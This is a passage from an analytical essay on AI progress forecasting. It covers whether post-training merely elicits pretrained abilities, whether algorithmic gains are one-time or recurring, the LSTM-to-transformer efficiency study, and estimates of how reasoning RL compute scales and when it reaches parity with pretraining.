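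C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. The results support the hypothesis. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the pretrained Olmo3-32B to solve 72% of the GSM8K problems, while no pretrained model in the study solved more than 30% without help.

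Other results from the same study fit the hypothesis less well. The best that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4% on GSM8K, and that took a program of about six gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, the model reached 82.8%. If post-training only brought out existing abilities, the two ceilings should have been close. (The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the difference, and a better program for the pretrained model may exist.)

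A short program can also take a lot of computation to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program and leave out that computation. A lock's combination is only a few digits long, but trying every possible combination takes time. So even if post-training adds very little information to a model, developers may have good reason to spend heavily on it.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, combines the two views. It argues that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put in, but that this affects more than style, since long chains of thought raise scores on demanding reasoning tests. The same disagreement has continued over reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour from pretraining and another that questions whether it produces new reasoning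 patterns at all.

The hypothesis is roughly right about following instructions in conversation, which a good pretrained model can learn from a thousand examples or fewer. That part of the gain was limited, and developers achieved it quickly. The hypothesis is too strong for mathematics and coding, where more examples kept helping, with diminishing returns.

### The data levelled off while budgets grew

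From the start, adding variety to the training data helped more than adding volume. Wei and colleagues added types of task to FLAN's training one at a time, up to seven. Average performance on unseen tasks rose with every type except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. LIMA's 16-fold increase, by contrast, only added more examples of the same kind. A developer with money for post-training therefore had good reason to buy new kinds of data.

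Meta may have spent $10–20 million or more on human preference data for a single model, according to a guess by Interconnects based partly on rumours. Interconnects' *The state of post-training 2025* puts the price at $5 to $20 per comparison, so that sum would buy between half a million and four million comparisons. For the earlier InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that developers spend more on human data for post-training than on the compute. It quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Not all of that revenue comes from language models, so it is only a rough guide to post-training budgets.

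Developers also found cheaper substitutes for human data. An AI judgment costs less than a cent, at least 500 times less than a human one. Even so, Interconnects estimates that Tülu 3, an academic post-training project that bought no human data, cost over $1 million.

Developers scaled up post-training compute later. InstructGPT's post-training used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so OpenAI could have increased it 56-fold before the two were equal. Instruction tuning never needed that much compute, because it was limited by the supply of good examples and people to write them. Interconnects estimates that post-training may account for 40% or more of all training compute in models like o1, but much of that is reasoning RL. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, post-training was still a small part of the total when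 developers began to scale it up for reasoning.

Post-training has therefore been a series of gains, some of them bounded. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues thought that simple ways of choosing among many answers, such as taking a majority vote, might be one-time gains, because they are obvious and hard to improve on. They expected tool use and methods for generating training data to keep getting better. They also found new gains on top of old ones. For example, having people check every step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, improved a verifier as much as about eight times more training compute would have.

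Instruction tuning in the narrow sense did saturate, at least for conversation, but post-training as a whole did not. Anyone who cites the episode as a precedent has to specify which one they mean. In 2023, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from LIMA that more instruction data would do little for chatbots. But the release of o1 in 2024 would have refuted a forecast that post-training was finished as a source of progress. The distinction also matters for reasoning RL, because returns to training on today's mathematics and coding problems may run out while developers keep finding other uses for the compute.

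## If gains are one-time, why has overall progress been steady?

Chinchilla, the switch to GPUs and instruction tuning for conversation each gave a one-time gain. Yet by the standard estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. There are two main explanations. Developers may have found a new gain whenever an old one ran out. Or a few changes, especially the switch to transformers, may have given larger gains as training runs grew.

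Both explanations can be true, but a succession of gains continues only if researchers keep finding new methods, while a switch that helps more at larger scale keeps adding to progress only if budgets grow. "Steady" is also a loose description. Including error bars, the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which could hide a lot of unevenness.

### Greenblatt's argument from the trend

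Ryan Greenblatt made the case for a succession of gains in Redwood Research's 2025 post on RL scale-ups. He was answering people who expected a jump once companies had better RL environments, the automatically graded tasks on which a model practises. His argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from many hard-won advances. From inside a company, a lot of them look big enough to break the trend, but together they only produce it.
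2. Companies change their priorities all the time. A company that moves effort into RL environments takes it from something that wasn't much worse, so it gains only the difference.
3. Companies were already making moves like this while the trend line was forming. A forecaster who adds the next move on top of the line is counting it twice.
4. Without new advances, progress would have slowed. If no promising ideas were in sight, that would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

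Greenblatt thinks advances have kept coming because the effort going into AI has grown exponentially. He also says that advances could run out by chance, or that RL environments could turn out to be a much better use of money than anything else, which would push progress above the trend.

He expects most advances not to stand out from the trend line because he thinks a fourfold gain in effective compute equals only about half a year of progress. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about ten months.

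He thinks perhaps two advances in the last 20 years or so massively broke the trend. One was deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet, and the other, which he marks "maybe", was scaling up generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He thinks reasoning models probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend, but not by enough to count. That is about one break per decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or one every 20. If such breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%, or between 14% and 35% across his range.

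### A straight line made of S-curves

Suppose a new method arrives every year, and each eventually gives a gain of one order of magnitude. Developers collect the gain slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again:

gain = 1/(1 + e^(−2(t − m)))

Here t is the time in years and m is the date when a method reaches half of its final value. A single method takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of that value. Because the methods overlap, the total grows by one order of magnitude every year, and the growth rate varies by only about 0.2% within the year.

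Now remove a method that would have reached its halfway point at the end of year 3. The table gives growth in orders of magnitude per year:

| Year | Contribution of the missing method | Growth with every method | Growth without that one method | Growth if no later method arrives either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
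| 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

If one new method fails to appear, growth slows for a few years and then recovers, leaving the field a year behind. If new methods stop appearing altogether, growth falls from 88% of its normal rate to 12% in two years. The trend line is equally straight beforehand in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from it alone whether the next method will arrive.

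Overall progress can be steady even if the methods don't arrive on a tight schedule. If one came every two years instead of every year, average growth would halve, but it would vary by only about 14% either way. That variation is too small to see in the data on training efficiency.

### Do companies move resources that well?

The history of the field fits poorly with the claim that companies keep shifting effort to the best available use. Developers trained oversized models for about two years after Kaplan's rule appeared. Researchers had CUDA from 2007, but AlexNet came only in 2012. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, one commenter compared the argument to the efficient-market hypothesis and doubted that it applies to companies short of people and ways to test ideas. Another pointed out that Anthropic needed about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google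 more than two years.

The argument can still hold in a weaker form, in which companies allocate their resources badly but find and fix their mistakes at a roughly constant rate. But then it is little more than extrapolation, and only as reliable as the trend it extends. One complaint in the same discussion is that METR's time-horizon trend, on which Greenblatt relies heavily, was noisy and only about two years old. A trend that short may include only one or two large jumps.

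Another objection is that both of his trend breaks depended on hardware and money. AlexNet ran on GPUs, and large-scale pretraining needed companies to pay for thousands of linked GPUs. If that is typical, the next break is more likely to come from a change in the total budget than from a better way of dividing it.

Greenblatt's own forecasts have since partly tested the argument. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that several models in a row had beaten his expectations and that time horizons had doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a decent amount faster. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

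This counts against his general expectation of a steady rate more than against his specific claim about RL environments. He did raise his opinion of how well RL works, but he expected a fast 2026 because of a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better software for running models on long tasks. Epoch AI's fit is harder to reconcile with the idea that the trend already included the move to reasoning. In that fit, the trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as the trend for non-reasoning models, although other accelerating curves fit any single metric about as well.

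### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of what they have read. In a 2025 study, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of the field's progress came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

They began with ablations, which means removing one improvement at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Their transformer had only 3.6 million parameters. No single component was worth as much as a factor of two:

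| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs to each layer rather than the outputs | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Different learning rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, they measured a loss of 1.33×, although the separate results implied 3.55×. (Individual training curves, rather than fitted ones, gave 2.7×.) They suspect that removing one component alone does extra damage because the others were designed to work with it. The S-curve example above therefore overstates the combined effect of successive gains, because it assumes that they add up in full.

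Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss.

| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later components hardly changed the slope. The LSTM improves more slowly. To reach the same loss, it needs more compute than a transformer by a factor that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Over the range tested, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one.

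Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 scale they also used for the Chinchilla correction. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency by 352×. Multiplying this by 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× for everything else, including an assumed 2× for mixtures of experts, gives a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that total.

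### Progress that depends on the yardstick

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger, even if nobody improves the transformer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rounded exponents above imply that this advantage grows about 70% a year. This explains the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues report for mixture-of-experts models measured against LSTMs. Dense transformers benefit from scale in the same way, so mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones, and their rate of improvement by that measure is zero. A researcher could go on measuring rapid progress against LSTMs long after the methods had stopped improving.

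The figure of zero depends on mixtures of experts giving the same 2× gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. If either is right, the series also improves against dense transformers, and an even larger share of past progress came from methods whose gains grow with scale.

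The study's largest weakness is its extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. It also depends on a difference of only 0.026 between two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve constrained to match a loss they had measured. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

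In all these cases, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the total gain. That conclusion is more reliable than the 352× figure, but it could also change if someone found better settings for large LSTMs, which researchers have studied far less than transformers.

### Evidence from a fixed scale

Progress has continued even where the size of the training run stayed about the same, which suggests that growing budgets don't explain all of it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest running since 2024, contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss, on fixed data and eight GPUs, as fast as they can. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that the compute needed for this task has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019, or roughly 30-fold in total. Nearly all the records were modest improvements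 on the previous one.

That is good evidence for a succession of small gains, though some of the tricks may work only at that size. The speedrun data imply a 6.8× gain from 2019 to 2023, while the earlier ablation and scaling experiments predict 2.85× at this scale. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

The two explanations seem about equally important. Efficiency improved 1.6× a year at fixed scale, and larger runs added a further 1.63× a year when measured against LSTMs. Multiplying the two gives 2.6× a year, close to the standard estimate of 2.83×. The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different years and use different baselines.

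Anson Ho of Epoch AI, first author on the eight-month estimate, accepts that scale matters but thinks better data also plays a large role. Writing in February 2026, he notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this improvement, unlike gains that appear only in larger runs.

### Byrnes's account and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from Gundlach's study. He argues that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects developers continuing to benefit from the switch to transformers. If transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, the standard method would record a tenfold improvement over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Byrnes estimates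 that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×.

He puts engineering work that fits training to particular hardware in a separate category. This work never ends, because the hardware keeps changing, but its gains have a ceiling. One reply supports him with figures for the share of their chips' peak speed that large training runs achieved: 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers kept finding improvements, but larger clusters cancelled them out. This fits Greenblatt's fourth step well, since it took a steady stream of one-time gains to keep the figure from falling.

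Other replies challenge the small total that Byrnes allows for better algorithms:

- Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations. The reply with the hardware figures lists more than a dozen others from DeepSeek and Kimi models and claims that one of them, the Muon optimiser, is worth about 2× by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× after comments like this. One of the study's authors answered that it covers only 2012 to 2023, before most of these methods.
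- The standard method could in principle separate time from scale, because it uses many models of different sizes and dates. If later models with the same compute were no better, it should find no progress. The commenter who raised this conceded that time and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.
- Small experiments may miss gains that appear only in large models. Byrnes had allowed for minor inaccuracies in Gundlach's accounting, but the commenter thought that the errors could easily be large.

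The last reply weakens Byrnes's 10× figure the most, because it applies to every method that researchers have tested only on small models. But it would not support the idea that progress came mainly from a steady flow of new algorithms, since gains of that kind also depend on larger training runs.

### A limit on one gain and the slope of the trend

To predict a slowdown, a forecaster has to show that a gain has a limit and that no successor of similar size will arrive within a year or two. If the gain grows with scale, the forecaster also has to show that training runs will stop growing.

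The supply of new one-time gains may depend on compute. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where it hardly helped because memory was not a problem. It became important when models grew. Ho thinks that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

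If compute stopped growing, progress could therefore slow for two reasons, because old switches would stop gaining value and new ones would stay undiscovered. Forethought notes that, by the same reasoning, past rates are a poor guide to whether future progress will be faster or slower, since each new level of compute may make a better or worse set of methods available.

### Why the famous cases mislead

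Chinchilla, GPUs and instruction tuning are well known because they produced large gains. People rarely write about the neglected inputs that developers scaled up for little gain, so these cases can't show how often scaling up a neglected input produces large gains.

Studies of algorithms have the same problem. Josephson and his colleagues chose methods that had lasted through several generations of models. Gundlach acknowledges that his team picked the improvements that had mattered most historically, which favours methods that keep working or get better at scale. The speedrun helps correct for this because it logs every record, including the dull ones, though it leaves out failed attempts.

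Hindsight also affects which gains people call one-time. A gain's limit is easy to see years after developers have exhausted it. The switch to transformers also happened once, but it rarely appears on lists of one-time gains, perhaps because it is still producing improvements. A list of only exhausted gains will make the next one look more limited than it may be.

For the overall trend, the bias is in the opposite direction, toward expecting progress to continue. Each of the famous gains was followed by another source of progress. If none had followed, AI would probably have attracted less money and fewer forecasters, and fewer people would be studying its precedents. These three cases are therefore weak evidence that a new source will follow next time.

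## How closely does reasoning RL resemble the earlier cases?

In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, Amodei wrote that reasoning RL was still very early on its scaling curve. All developers were spending little on it, and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to spend hundreds of millions or billions. He called this a "crossover point", because a powerful new method can improve quickly while it is still cheap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him also using the phrase for a period when several companies could make good reasoning models, which he expected to end soon as everyone moved further up the curve.

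With reasoning RL, as with the move to GPUs and the Chinchilla correction, developers neglected an input and then rushed to spend more on it. It is harder to compare what happens after the rush, because that depends on the amount of RL that developers already do and on how much additional RL improves models.

### How much compute RL takes

OpenAI's evidence for the tenfold step from o1 to o3 is a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart does not specify which training compute it includes, but Josh You of Epoch AI argued that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. An early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model trained on so little compute in total would be unlikely to score that high. The chart shows only relative amounts, so You looked to open models for absolute ones.

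The figure of 20% of pretraining for DeepSeek's R1 comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which pieced it together from DeepSeek's papers:

1. The main RL stage had about 8,000 steps.
2. At each step the model wrote 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, at about 4,000 tokens an answer. That makes roughly 2 trillion tokens.
3. Each token took about 8 operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters, for a total of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
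4. Pretraining had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number of questions per step was a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI warned that the true number could quite plausibly be half that. DeepSeek later reported that this stage took 100,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

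The two figures are not compatible. To do 6 × 10²³ operations in 100,000 hours, each chip would have needed about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ a second, and Epoch AI had assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The true share was therefore probably about 4%, or less if the chips ran less efficiently during RL than during pretraining. (This covers R1-Zero, the first version. DeepSeek ran a further round of RL for R1 itself.)

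| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | estimate from tokens generated |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | reported GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 4% | reported GPU-hours |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 100% | bar chart in the launch video |

The two lowest figures are weak evidence about the leading developers. Before RL, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained their models on reasoning generated by o3-mini and R1, so they benefited from RL that other companies had paid for. The Grok 4 figure is also weak evidence because it comes from a July 2025 launch presentation. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

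### Ten months to parity

You's forecast depends on RL growing by three orders of magnitude a year while the total budget grows by 0.6. If pretraining grows at the same rate as the total budget, RL gains 2.4 orders of magnitude on it each year. RL starts at 1% of pretraining, two orders of magnitude behind, so it catches up after 2/2.4 years, or ten months.

Neither the starting share nor the pace is certain. You allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months, which gives these times to parity:

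| RL's starting share of pretraining | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 4% | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 20% | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |

At the middle pace, a 200-fold difference in the starting share changes the date by only a year. So the conclusion that the catch-up had to be short is much more reliable than any estimate of how much RL went into o1. But it depends on You's figure for the pace, which comes from a single pair of models.

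RL compute growth slows abruptly at parity, because from then on it can grow only as fast as the budget. An increase that used to take four months then takes about 20 months. The surge in training compute after AlexNet lasted for years but was slower, doubling every 3.4 months, while RL compute at You's pace doubles about every five weeks.

Josh You thought o3 was very likely not at the ceiling, and he did not conclude that progress in reasoning would stop. He allowed that better data and algorithms, rather than compute, might have produced most of the gains so far. He also noted that the arithmetic leaves out the cost of experiments. If developers need many experiments to find good problems and reward methods, the final training run may be a small part of their spending, and RL may not scale as far as the compute used in that run suggests.

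### A tenfold gain that is expensive to use

Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain for early reasoning models compares each model with the one it was built on, and the pairs are partly guesswork. Epoch AI treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and it paired o3 with GPT-4o, although OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. It also ignored other improvements in training methods and thinks this may have made the estimate too low. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on an AIME-style test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points, but benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, on which reasoning models do best.

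Taken at face value, the gain from reasoning training is larger than Chinchilla's factor of two or three, and developers got it for less than 20% more training compute. But reasoning training makes models more expensive to run, while Chinchilla made them cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20.

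### Ord's case against further scaling

Ord estimates that RL compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute (the compute a model uses when it answers). He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The model's AIME score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, a slope half as steep. The later chart that includes o3 is consistent with this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

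Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to use longer chains of thought. For the same pair of Claude models, he estimated how much better the reasoning model would be if it wrote no more than its predecessor, and attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
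| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME-style test | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's calculation split the gain about evenly. It counted all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement with extended thinking off as coming from training, even though the model already writes more than its predecessor in that setting. Ord's division better isolates the effect of RL, although it relies on the same guess about which model came from which.

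His argument about cost does not depend on that guess. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs 0.01, the first tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9%, and the second raises it to 2. RL then costs as much as pretraining, and a third tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A developer whose budget grows fourfold a year would need about 15 months to afford that third increase, with nothing left over for a larger pretraining run.

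Ord therefore expected another jump or two from RL and then the end of cheap scaling. He estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain between one GPT generation and the next. This is his least certain number. Two earlier studies, one about board games, suggest that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, and Ord squares the 1,000 to get the equivalent increase in RL compute. If the right figure were 300 instead of 1,000, his estimate would fall from a million to 90,000.

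### Two replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that an exchange rate between RL and inference misses the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. He said that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 even when both have a great deal of inference compute. He asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by running the pretrained-only version with 100 times more inference compute, as Ord's exchange rate seems to imply.

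Kokotajlo expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three. Models would learn to reason for even longer, and customers would pay more for the longer tasks this makes possible. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but answered that developers then have to pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and few would pay a thousand times that.

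Another commenter found a gap in Ord's explanation of why RL scales poorly. Ord pointed out that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But if a method always needs 10,000 times more compute, its curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic chart without getting flatter. The curve would be flatter only if the method became less efficient as training went on.

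Longer answers can have this effect. During R1's training, the average answer grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps, which halves the slope. Ord conceded that his explanation did not have quite the right shape, and thought longer answers might explain much of what he had seen.

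The dispute is over whether the slope on OpenAI's chart will last, not over the slope itself. Ord's numbers imply that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain. The commenter guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, partly because developers had so far found it cheaper to add compute than to add problems, and would add more problems as compute became expensive.

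### A toy model of the catch-up

Like the Chinchilla correction, reasoning RL involves a ratio to set right, but it is also an input that developers can go on increasing. A toy model separates the two effects:

capability = a·log₁₀(P) + b·log₁₀(R)

P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. Setting a to 1 and b to 0.2 gives the earlier illustration, in which ten times more pretraining adds one unit of capability, but 0.2 was an arbitrary value. The commenter's less favourable guess gives b = 1/2, and Ord's numbers give b = 1/3. If pretraining grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and RL by 3 until parity and 0.6 afterwards, capability grows at these rates:

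| Assumption | Before RL | During the catch-up | After parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1/2, and returns hold up | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| b = 1/3, and returns hold up | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| b = 1/2, and returns end at parity | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Progress slows by half or more at parity under every assumption, so a slowdown at that point would be poor evidence that RL had stopped producing gains. The much smaller gap between 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.9 distinguishes a level shift from a lasting rate change.

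Ord's exchange rate also implies a larger lasting gain than his conclusion suggests. If b is 1/3 and budgets keep growing fourfold a year, progress after parity is still a third faster than it was before reasoning RL. His pessimism is justified for a developer who wants to keep raising RL compute tenfold every few months, but less so for one who raises everything together.

With b at 1/2, RL adds 1.25 units, or about two years of progress at the old rate, during a ten-month catch-up. This slightly overstates the gain, because the model assumes that pretraining keeps its pace and RL is added on top. If developers had to fit RL into the same total budget, pretraining at parity would be half as large as otherwise, which would reduce the gain by 0.3 units.

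Correcting the ratio accounts for a limited part of the gain. For a fixed budget, the best split in this model is R/P = b/a, the point where moving a little compute from P to R makes no difference. RL should then take a third of the budget if b is 1/2 and a quarter if b is 1/3. Raising RL from 1% of the budget to its best share is equivalent to multiplying the whole budget by 2.5 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

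In this model, at least, the gain from rebalancing compute toward RL, which is the part of reasoning RL that resembles Chinchilla, is thus about as large as Chinchilla's. Small departures from the optimal split also matter just as little. A developer who goes all the way to parity uses only 6% or 14% more compute than necessary, so parity is a convenient but arbitrary marker for the end of the catch-up.

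### No established best split

Hoffmann and colleagues gave developers a rule for how many training tokens to use per parameter. Nobody has published a comparable rule for dividing compute between pretraining and RL at the scale of the leading models, and the small studies that exist disagree.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the total budget to give RL rose from 5% to 32% as that budget grew.

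The toy model's constant best share is therefore too simple. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining and RL strengthen each other. Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster with RL, and a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics. In the toy model's terms, b rises as pretraining grows. If that holds for much larger models, progress after parity would be faster than in the table.

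The result depends on the measure of success, though. Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the model's single attempt was right. When they allowed 16 attempts, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a different answer for large budgets. In its calculations, the best share of compute for RL rises at first and then falls as the total budget grows, and pretraining always receives the most. The model also includes fine-tuning on examples as a third use of compute, and noisier examples shift the balance toward RL. Neither study covers budgets close to those of the leading developers, so it is unknown whether the best share for RL rises or falls at that scale.

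Developers may not need to know the best split of compute exactly. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide a human annotation budget between supervised examples and RL. It found that a broad range of splits do nearly as well as the best one, and that the range generally widens as models grow. This result concerns annotation rather than compute, but in Chinchilla, too, loss changes little near the optimum.

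Developers can also misallocate compute within the RL stage. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), the best split of a fixed RL budget between generating attempts, updating the model and grading depends on model size and the type of feedback. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with compute and then levels off. Developers who have chosen these settings badly can get further one-time gains by correcting them, without spending more. Progress in reasoning might therefore outlast the catch-up for reasons unrelated to the returns to compute.

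### Do the returns to RL level off?

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the largest public study of how RL scales. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, 100,000 of them on one run of a model with 8 billion parameters. They describe the pass rate after RL compute C, the share of attempts that solve a problem, as

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and closely predicted the pass rate over the remaining 50,000.

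This formula has a ceiling, which a model can approach quickly. In a set of 16,000-hour runs, the best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, and a further tenfold increase adds at most the remaining 10%. If the same curve applied to the leading models, the returns to RL would have ended long ago.

The formula probably does not describe OpenAI's results, because it applies to a fixed model and fixed data. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. OpenAI's scores for o1 and o3 kept rising as compute grew by four orders of magnitude, but the company may well have added problems, allowed longer reasoning or changed the base model over that range. Its chart does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of compute.

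The more important question is what raises the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found several ways:

- Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- Raising the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.
- Larger batches of problems had a similar effect.
- A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

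Many popular refinements mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. The review *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly distinguishes the data, which set what a model can reach, from the optimisation method, which sets how efficiently it gets there. The division is not strict, since numerical precision is part of the method and raised the ceiling in one setup. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. The gains from the components overlapped, much as those from transformer improvements did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

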